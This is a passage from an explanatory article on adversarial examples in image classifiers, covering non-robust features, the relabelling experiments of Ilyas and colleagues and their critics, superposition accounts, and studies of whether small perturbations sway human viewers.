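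The definitions of useful and non-robust features don't mention people. With a perturbation budget of 8 steps, the wing bar that separated the two invented brown birds is a useful, non-robust feature, even though expert birdwatchers rely on it. Ilyas and colleagues also describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but that claim goes beyond the definitions, and their experiments involved no human observers.

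### Training on labels that look wrong

Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations contain information that helps with unaltered pictures:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Give each training picture a new label t. In one version t is random. In the other, each class takes the label of the next class on the list, so that in CIFAR-10 all cats become "deer".
3. Perturb each picture until the network answers t. For CIFAR-10 the 2-norm of the change is at most 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.
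4. Train a new network on the perturbed pictures with their new labels, and test it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set is a collection of mistakes. These are the accuracies on the unaltered test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
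| perturbed, labels of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more striking one, because a network that learned only what people see in those pictures would call every cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. (Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret. Of the 203 ImageNet classes that it combines, 118 are dogs, so unless the test set corrects for this, always answering "dog" would score 58%.)

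The new networks can only have learned the correct labels from the perturbations, so the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of class t.

If different networks pick up the same fragile patterns, that would also explain why an attack on one often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the set with shifted labels. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, which fits this explanation.

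The effect also occurs in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with random labels on five datasets, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Mouton and colleagues write that a specialist would find the images unchanged but mislabelled. However, no specialist looked at them, and at 32 × 32 pixels they contain little of what a radiologist normally sees.

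### Leaving the fragile features out

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with as few non-robust features as possible. They used the numbers g(x) that an adversarially trained network computes just before choosing a label. For each training picture x, they altered a different, randomly chosen picture to produce xᵣ, whose numbers g(xᵣ) were as close as possible to g(x), as measured by ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂. They then gave xᵣ the label of x. Any pattern that this network does not use should then be unrelated to the label.

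As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without any adversarial training. The last two columns show accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with the 2-norm as the limit:

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
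| ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures made ordinary training produce a partly robust network, although more than two thirds of the robustness to perturbations of size 0.5 was lost. This is good evidence that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

The two experiments show that some adversarial perturbations manipulate patterns that predict labels. They don't show that all adversarial examples work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues explicitly don't claim that. Nobody tested whether people can see the patterns. The experiments also don't show that the patterns would predict labels in pictures from other sources. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so a quirk of how they were gathered or compressed could predict labels in both.

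Mouton and colleagues have evidence on the third claim. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, first on normal test images and then on images with blur, noise, altered contrast or compression:

| Images | Ordinary, normal test | Adversarial, normal test | Ordinary, degraded | Adversarial, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

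The non-robust features helped on images like those in training but hurt on degraded ones, except in the case of pneumonia. The degradations were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not train the networks to handle them. Such training might have narrowed the gap.

Such features may also mislead a network on unaltered pictures, because a feature that predicts the label on average can still indicate the wrong one in a particular picture. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features.

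### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, along with a response from Ilyas and colleagues. In one reply, Gabriel Goh asked whether the relabelled pictures really contained only non-robust features. A perturbation toward "dog" might add a trace of a robust feature, and with random labels even a slight trace would raise accuracy. Goh found that this leakage accounts for some of the accuracy, an amount Ilyas and colleagues describe as small. The version with shifted labels is less open to this objection, because a network that learned from the robust features there would give wrong answers.

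Eric Wallace objected that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another network's errors. He showed that a network can also learn a good deal from unaltered pictures labeled with another network's wrong answers. In the Ilyas experiment, however, the new labels were random or followed a fixed rule, so anything the second network learned from the first had to come through the perturbations.

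Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. His attack pushes one network's prediction toward the wrong label t while keeping the predictions of several other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points, at the original label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label and shifted-label experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Training on Nakkiran's examples gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

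Nakkiran's perturbations therefore exploit a weakness of one network, and they are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small rotations, crops and colour shifts to both kinds of example, the ordinary ones kept their false label 95% of the time, while 86% of Nakkiran's went back to the correct label.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They reply that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, even if networks have other weaknesses. That is right, but it leaves open how many of the perturbations that attackers normally find are of each type.

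Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. For each successful attack on a network, they asked how much the average answer of four sister networks changed between the original picture and the altered one. They divided this by the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the sister networks respond as if to a different object, and a score near 0 means that they hardly respond. Below are the shares of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored under 0.1:

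| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under 0.1 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at 1/255, where the noise is most plausibly invisible, relied on quirks of a single network, while almost all of those at 8/255, where the noise can be visible, changed features that the sister networks also respond to. A low score may sometimes mean only that the attack changed a shared feature slightly, and Crawford and colleagues think the two types lie on a continuum. Still, "imperceptible perturbation" seems to cover at least two different weaknesses, in proportions that depend on the budget.

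### Useful for which kind of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that patterns which look like noise can be useful in any deep sense. Every test so far had used supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled pictures. In this setting, even a meaningless mark becomes a "useful" feature if an attacker stamps it on all training pictures of dogs. Li and colleagues proposed that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of training.

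Researchers used the matching method to build robust and non-robust picture sets, then trained networks on them in three ways that need no labels: recognising two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the same training on natural pictures. Across these three methods and supervised learning, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust set scored 0.65 with supervised learning but only 0.14 with noise removal.

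Li and colleagues report that non-robust features taken from the other kinds of network don't carry over either, so the failure isn't limited to the original non-robust set, which came from a supervised network. Similarly, attacks transfer poorly between different kinds of training, even with the same architecture, but well between different architectures with the same kind of training.

So non-robust features are less general than Ilyas and colleagues' title suggests. Whether they are "not real" depends on what counts as a real feature. A small wing bar could fail the same test even though it identifies a bird's species, because detecting it would do little to help a network that learns by filling in hidden patches.

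Li and colleagues also attacked the networks trained on the robust set, using AutoAttack with an infinity-norm bound of 4/255. A supervised network kept only about 12% accuracy, and the others did worse. They concluded that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability lies in the model. Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness. Their network trained on a robust set had 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network they used to build the set.

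But they explain it differently. If the robust set contained no non-robust features, the remaining attacks should depend on quirks of one network. Yet at 8/255 only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored under 0.1. When Crawford and colleagues used the newly trained network to build another set of pictures, these resembled the non-robust set. The "robust" pictures apparently still contained fragile patterns, which the network learned again through ordinary training. On this account, the low accuracy is due more to the difficulty of filtering a dataset than to a separate flaw in the model, though Nakkiran's examples show that such flaws exist.

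### Features that share directions inside a network

A more recent line of work looks for the cause in the way networks store features. A layer with 500 values can represent 500 features without any overlap by giving each one its own direction in a 500-dimensional space. It can represent many more if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

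aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

Interference is the sum of the small amounts that other active features add to a feature's reading. It stays small in an ordinary picture because only a few features are active. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "dog", as much as a real dog might. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, because they contain small amounts of many unrelated things.

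Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions. In very small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Projected gradient descent attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network and test the effect on robustness, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

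In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task that avoids the usual doubt about whether a perturbation has changed the correct label. Each input consists of groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. Researchers can therefore recalculate the label after a perturbation, without asking a person or assuming that small changes preserve it.

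When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between classes (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct class.

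The same task offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

For image classifiers the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between classes in a network's last layer with the effect of real attacks on each class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when that layer had only two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Strong regularisation, which pushes a network to use fewer dimensions than it has, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but haven't shown that it is necessary.

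*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) relates these overlaps to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, labeling the weak ones non-robust. At every setting tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. But the weak features were 30 times fainter than the strong ones, so a network gains little by storing them once an attacker can swamp them. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, and Elimadi notes that the method still needs testing on real networks.

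Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that, on the superposition account, the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. A perturbation then need not correspond to any single pattern that a person could learn to see. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the experiment with relabelled pictures, because the interfering combinations are made of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this.

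### Three ways to be foreign to people

Writers often call non-robust features "imperceptible" or "non-human" without saying which sense they intend. They may mean that a pattern is too faint or too fine to see, that people see it but ignore it when they name the object, or that people attend to it but do not know what it indicates.

Networks can classify pictures using fine detail that people can barely see. *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) splits CIFAR-10 pictures into a smooth part, which looks much like the original, and a part with only the finest detail, which looks almost empty. It shows selected pictures where a network labelled the nearly empty part correctly and the smooth part wrongly. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019)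 provides more systematic evidence. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures with only fine detail left were right more than half the time.

Yin and colleagues had to boost the contrast of those pictures for print because the detail was too faint for readers to see. As with the stripes on a screen, whether people can see the detail depends as much on the viewing conditions as on the pattern.

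Networks can rely on features that people see but mostly ignore when identifying objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22% of the time.

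Later networks rely less on texture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports 87% shape choices for a very large network. Models that also handle text fall in between. *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that rewording the question alone moved one model's share of shape choices between 49% and 72%.

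The original finding is now disputed as well. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that a forced choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network needs either one. When they removed shape, texture and colour one at a time, they found that the older networks depend mostly on local shape (small pieces of outline) and that newer designs depend on it less. On either reading, the older networks weighted visible information differently from people, but it is no longer safe to summarise the difference as networks using texture and people using shape.

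Networks can use features that are visible but meaningless to people. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which doctors do not know how to do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals outside the training data.

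The researchers then tested whether simple features could explain the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, while the patients' diseases and breast density each gave 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build did not help much. The networks still performed well when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, or covered parts of the image. They also performed well when the researchers removed either the coarse or the fine detail, even where no anatomy was recognisable any more.

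These tests rule out each of the proposed clues as the main one, but they don't identify the pattern. Because the pattern survives in both coarse and fine detail, at least part of it is probably within the range that people can see. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings such as field of view and contrast affect the prediction, so some of the signal may come from how staff took and processed the images.

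The three kinds call for different remedies. Boosting the contrast can reveal a faint pattern, and training can teach people to use one they ignore, as it did with the moths. For a pattern without a known meaning, neither may be enough. When Li and colleagues generated pictures that contained only non-robust features, the results looked like noise, which people can see perfectly well but cannot interpret. (Whether such patterns nevertheless influence people's choices is a separate question, which calls for experiments with human participants.)

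### Real regularities or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked what kind of thing these patterns are. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues count against the usual view before 2019, that networks had memorised accidental noise in their training pictures. The patterns help networks classify new pictures, which such noise would not do. But a pattern can predict well even if we can learn nothing about the object from it.

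Buckner compares the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" to cover things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People expect emeralds examined after that date to be green, but it is hard to say what justifies this. A network that relies on a non-robust feature likewise uses a category that fits all the data so far but that no person would have chosen.

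Some of these categories may be real regularities that only a machine can detect. Others may be artefacts, which arise from the instrument or the method. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera. It reliably indicates a bright light near the edge of the picture, but it is not a property of the scene. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts for deep learning before they can decide which patterns to trust.

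The answer affects what an adversarial example is. If the faint speckle in the dog pictures comes from the structure of fur, the network is using sound evidence, and the attacker has planted false evidence. The network still misidentifies the animal, but it makes the same kind of mistake as an expert misled by a bird with a painted wing bar. This also casts doubt on the assumption that nothing relevant in the picture has changed, because the attacker has turned one genuine sign of a dog into a sign of a cat.

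Now suppose that the speckle comes from the camera that took most of the dog pictures. It still predicts the label in every test picture from the same source. But the network was relying on the wrong feature even when it answered correctly, and the attack only exposes a mistake that pictures from a different camera would also have exposed. Mouton and colleagues' degraded images suggest that many non-robust features in medical images are unreliable in this way, although blurring can also hide a real sign of disease.

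Nakkiran's examples are the clearest errors, because they exploit the quirks of one network and nothing in the picture, including anything an attacker added, supports the answer. Interference between features is less clearly an error, since each feature may be a real sign of something even when their sum is not a sign of a dog.

One way to check for artefacts is to test whether a pattern still predicts the label in pictures from other cameras, clinics or countries. The race predictions passed this test, but it cannot exclude an artefact that all the sources share, such as a common way of positioning patients or processing X-rays.

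## Human responses to small adversarial perturbations

A perturbation that exploits only a quirk of one network or camera should not affect how people judge the picture. If people's answers still shift towards the attacker's label, the perturbation must contain something that people also respond to, even if they can't say what it is.

Researchers need separate tests for whether people notice a perturbation and whether it influences them. To test noticing, they ask whether two pictures differ, or whether one looks altered. To test influence, they ask what a picture shows and check whether the perturbation has changed the answers. A viewer may see grain all over a picture of a panda and still call it a panda, or see nothing unusual and still be slightly more likely to answer "gibbon".

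### Brief displays

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations influence people who have very little time to judge an image. They perturbed photographs to mislead ten image networks at once, since an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also fitted each network with a filter that blurs a picture more towards its edges, as the eye does.

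The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels: dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made them large enough to notice, because the experiment tested whether perturbations influence people's choices, not whether people can see them.

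Noise can cause errors simply by degrading a picture. To control for this, the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down, which preserves every p-norm. The upright perturbations misled two other networks on 57% to 89% of pictures, while the inverted ones misled them on at most 1.5%.

People made more errors with the upright perturbations too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

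In another condition, neither label was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed by up to 40 steps towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label significantly more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. A general loss of image quality can't explain this preference. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

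Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright noise and 8.9% with inverted noise. They concede that the upright noise may have covered details people need to tell the animals apart, which could explain some of the extra errors.

### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a network gave an image. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and in all but one of their experiments asked them to guess its labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels "bagel" or "pinwheel", or coloured dots like television static, rather than altered photographs. Others were digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one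 corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface.

Most participants matched the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often people agreed with the network on average:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
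|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static, 8 pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 choices | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
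| Altered objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The first column of figures counts participants who matched the network more often than chance, so its near-universal agreement doesn't mean that nearly all answers matched. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches was above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants with exactly one match. A participant who guesses at random has a 26.4% chance of two or more matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so this method would count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in these two experiments matched the network on as many as half of the pictures.

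Still, 10% is five times the chance level. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and outline, and tested this with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each, so agreement by chance would be 25%. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% when those labels shared a visible feature with the picture. For example, the competing labels for a pattern with a bright orange curve were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had classified it as a volcano with over 99% confidence, choosing from 1,000 labels that included those three.

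The choice of pictures mattered as much. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the pictures that most resembled the network's label with those that least resembled it. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. The researchers chose both sets as extremes and chose competing labels that would make the task difficult, so none of these figures describes a typical adversarial image. But the original percentages also depended on a selection of images, and nobody has established what a representative selection would be.

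Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They also point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Their participants could recognise a likeness without believing it, whereas a classifier has to output the label that fits best. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can see some of what misleads a network, but weak evidence that people are misled by it too.

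### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to small perturbations, of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and removed the time limit. In one experiment, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. An attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked "Which image looks more cat-like?" or, in other blocks, which looked more like a truck.

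An omelette is neither, so participants can't answer by identifying the real object. Nor can they succeed by always picking the noisier copy, because the correct copy depends on the question. Averaged over the four sizes, the 389 participants chose the copy that matched the question 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

With changes of at most 2 steps, people chose the picture favored by the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. By the formula for choosing between two pictures, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. If we assume that the perturbation decides the answer on some trials and the rest are random guesses, it decides 4% of trials for people and 71% for the network.

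Two further experiments, each with about 390 people, also found a bias at 2 steps. In one, both copies showed, say, a cat, and the attack had made one copy more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People may simply have preferred a sharper picture. In the second experiment, one copy carried the perturbation and the other carried its mirror image, which may be less visible against that photograph. Neither objection applies to the omelette experiment, although its question is odd and people may have interpreted it differently.

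The 2-step changes may also have gone unnoticed. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This suggests influence without awareness, but people who feel they are guessing can sometimes still tell two pictures apart. On the panda, the median viewer noticed attack noise at 4 steps, so most people would plausibly miss 2, but thresholds vary between pictures. To settle this, the same participants would have to judge the same pairs twice, once for whether the copies differ and once for which is more cat-like.

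### Changes made with adversarially trained networks

These perturbations of photographs came mainly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared such perturbations with ones made by attacking adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it.

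They limited the 2-norm of the change to 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. By their estimate, random noise of that size leaves people's recognition intact. The results depended on where the change came from:

- Attacks on an ordinary network had a very weak effect on people's answers, and did not move them towards a chosen category.
- Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal, up to the same limit, did not do so either.
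- Attacks on a network trained to resist changes of up to 3 stopped about 90% of answers from naming the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular category, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% by chance.

The effect hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. It was about as strong for everyday pictures from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers named the chosen category. People resisted the perturbations better than networks did. The perturbation typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a second adversarially trained network to cause as many errors.

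A 2-norm of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two unrelated photographs, but not compared with what people can see. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values, it comes to 30/√150,528 × 255, or about 20 brightness steps per value, which is five times the level at which the median viewer noticed noise on the panda. The experiment therefore shows that one change can greatly affect people's judgment while another of equal size does it no harm, but not that invisible changes can turn a dog into a cat.

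### Why the choice of network matters

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, and people seem to use more of the patterns that remain.

A simplified example shows why this changes the attack. Suppose a network adds up evidence from two separate patterns: an outline that people also use, with a weight of 1, and a faint speckle that they don't, with a weight of 10. The attack that most changes the network's output for a given 2-norm changes each pattern in proportion to its weight. With a 2-norm of ε, it changes the outline by only ε × 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1ε, and the speckle by nearly ε. If adversarial training reduces the speckle's weight to 0, the attack changes only the outline, by the full ε. For ε = 30, the outline changes by about 3 before this training and by 30 after it.

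Gaziv and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly. They were partly following earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks respond to photographs more as the primate visual system does. But training a network to resist larger changes didn't always help. For a given perturbation budget, perturbations made with a network trained to resist changes of up to 10 disrupted people's answers less than those made with one trained to resist changes of up to 3.

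Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar pattern without adversarial training. They compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts directly. People judged which of two perturbed pictures looked more like the target, and they clearly preferred the pictures from self-attention networks (Cohen's d = 0.91, with a budget of 16 steps). The perturbations from these networks contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

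A perturbation budget is harmless to human judgment only if every perturbation within it is harmless. Tests with random noise or attacks on ordinary networks cover only a few directions, apparently including some of the least harmful. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people began to choose the target category in more than 10% of their answers when the perturbation's 2-norm reached about 9. For images of the size used in that experiment, a limit of 8/255 on each value allows a 2-norm of up to 12.2.

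A limit on the 2-norm lets an attacker change some pixels by far more than 8 steps, so this comparison doesn't prove that 8/255 is unsafe for large photographs. Gaziv and colleagues also tried a limit on each pixel and thought the pictures looked similarly altered, but they report no human results for 8/255. The evidence is more direct for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds that people could no longer label after an 8/255 attack on an adversarially trained network.

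Two papers continue this line of work. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that pictures on the border between two of a network's categories will look different to different people. If so, the average response to a perturbation could hide strong effects on some viewers. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) applies the approach to brain activity instead of people's answers.

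### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that these results don't mean that people have adversarial examples, and that the term needs the same definition for people as for networks. For any picture i that the viewer labels correctly and any other category t, a targeted adversarial example is a picture i + δ that the viewer assigns to t, where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and ε is small.

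The attacker can't choose a convenient starting picture or wrong answer, so hard pictures, ambiguous drawings and familiar visual illusions don't qualify. Nobody can produce them from an arbitrary photograph with a tiny change. A standard network does fail when attacked under these conditions. Wichmann and Geirhos got one to label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile without changing any pixel value by more than 1% of the range, or about 2.5 steps.

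They conjecture that no such change would make a person see a crocodile, and they describe a test that could prove them wrong. Viewers would look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the same 1% limit.

None of the experiments so far meets this standard. Wichmann and Geirhos object that Elsayed and colleagues used pairs of similar categories and conditions so difficult that people got only about 75% of the unaltered pictures right. The pictures also extended well beyond the centre of vision, which is where people see detail best. These choices made sense for detecting a small effect, but the results don't show what happens when someone can easily recognise the original.

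Veerabadran and colleagues' 2-step changes are within the 1% limit, but their participants only compared two copies of a picture. When people labeled single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers from one kind of animal to quite different ones, but their 2-norm budget of 30 is almost eight times the largest that the 1% limit allows.

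The conjecture depends on that limit. With a large enough ε it is trivially false, since an attacker could replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile. The smallest ε at which people give the chosen answer still has to be measured, but Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that it is lower than tests with ordinary networks implied. The researchers also caution that their networks are imperfect guides, so better networks might produce smaller changes that work.

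### Pictures that match only for the network

Networks can also respond in the same way to pictures that people see as different. Pictures that differ physically but produce the same response are called metamers. Wichmann and Geirhos describe work by Jenelle Feather and colleagues, who generated pictures that produced the same activity as a given image in one layer of a network. People could still recognise the object when the pictures matched the image in an early layer, but pictures matched in a late layer, close to the network's output, were no longer equivalent for people.

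A late-layer metamer changes people's response to an image but not the network's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. These images confirm that two images can look quite different to people even when the distance between them, measured in one layer of a network, is close to zero. They also limit what the experiments on influence can establish, because people and networks may both use some of the features that an attack changes and still differ greatly in what they ignore.

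### No effect, and no right answer

"Imperceptible" could be redefined to mean that a perturbation has no effect on people, whether or not they notice it. The 2-step changes would fail this test, even though most viewers probably don't notice them. Visible grain would pass if it left every answer unchanged.

Taken literally, the test is also too strict to be useful. Researchers need about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52% preference at the usual 5% significance level. With 490,000 choices, they could detect a preference of 50.2%. A large enough experiment may find some effect for almost any structured change, so the definition would need a tolerance. Small effects could still matter. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and Veerabadran and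 colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person can be reliable across a population. But Veerabadran and colleagues tested only categories of object, and did not test whether an attack could change an impression such as trustworthiness. People also rarely have to choose between two nearly identical pictures outside an experiment.

Whether a perturbation counts as imperceptible depends on the question participants are asked, as well as on the tolerance. Participants who had to choose which of two omelette images looked more like a cat were slightly biased toward the one perturbed toward "cat", but that doesn't mean any of them would have called it a cat.

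Another way to repair the definition is to let people decide the correct label. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this rules out human adversarial examples by definition, because people can never be wrong if the human answer always counts as correct. Requiring the change to be imperceptible also rules them out, because any change that affects what a person sees is, in that sense, perceptible. Elsayed and colleagues therefore define adversarial examples only by the intention to cause a mistake. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, a mistake is easy to identify because the correct answer doesn't depend on what a hurried person says.

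Once someone has edited a photograph, it has no independent correct label. For example, if an attacker fades the wing bar in a photograph of a bird, viewers may label it as a different species from the one photographed.

Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hurried viewers with unhurried ones. They assumed that the original label was still correct because people with unlimited time would generally still give it, so they could count hurried viewers' different answers as errors. This method can't identify errors by people who already have unlimited time, because there are no more careful viewers to compare them with. They conclude that anyone who wants to fool such people will first need a better source of truth than human labels.

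## Definitions that do not depend on visibility

Rating studies and LPIPS budgets are meant to measure what people see. Other definitions do not measure this. Some set the allowed changes by convention or by what a real attacker could do, and others require only that the correct label stay the same.

### An openly artificial test

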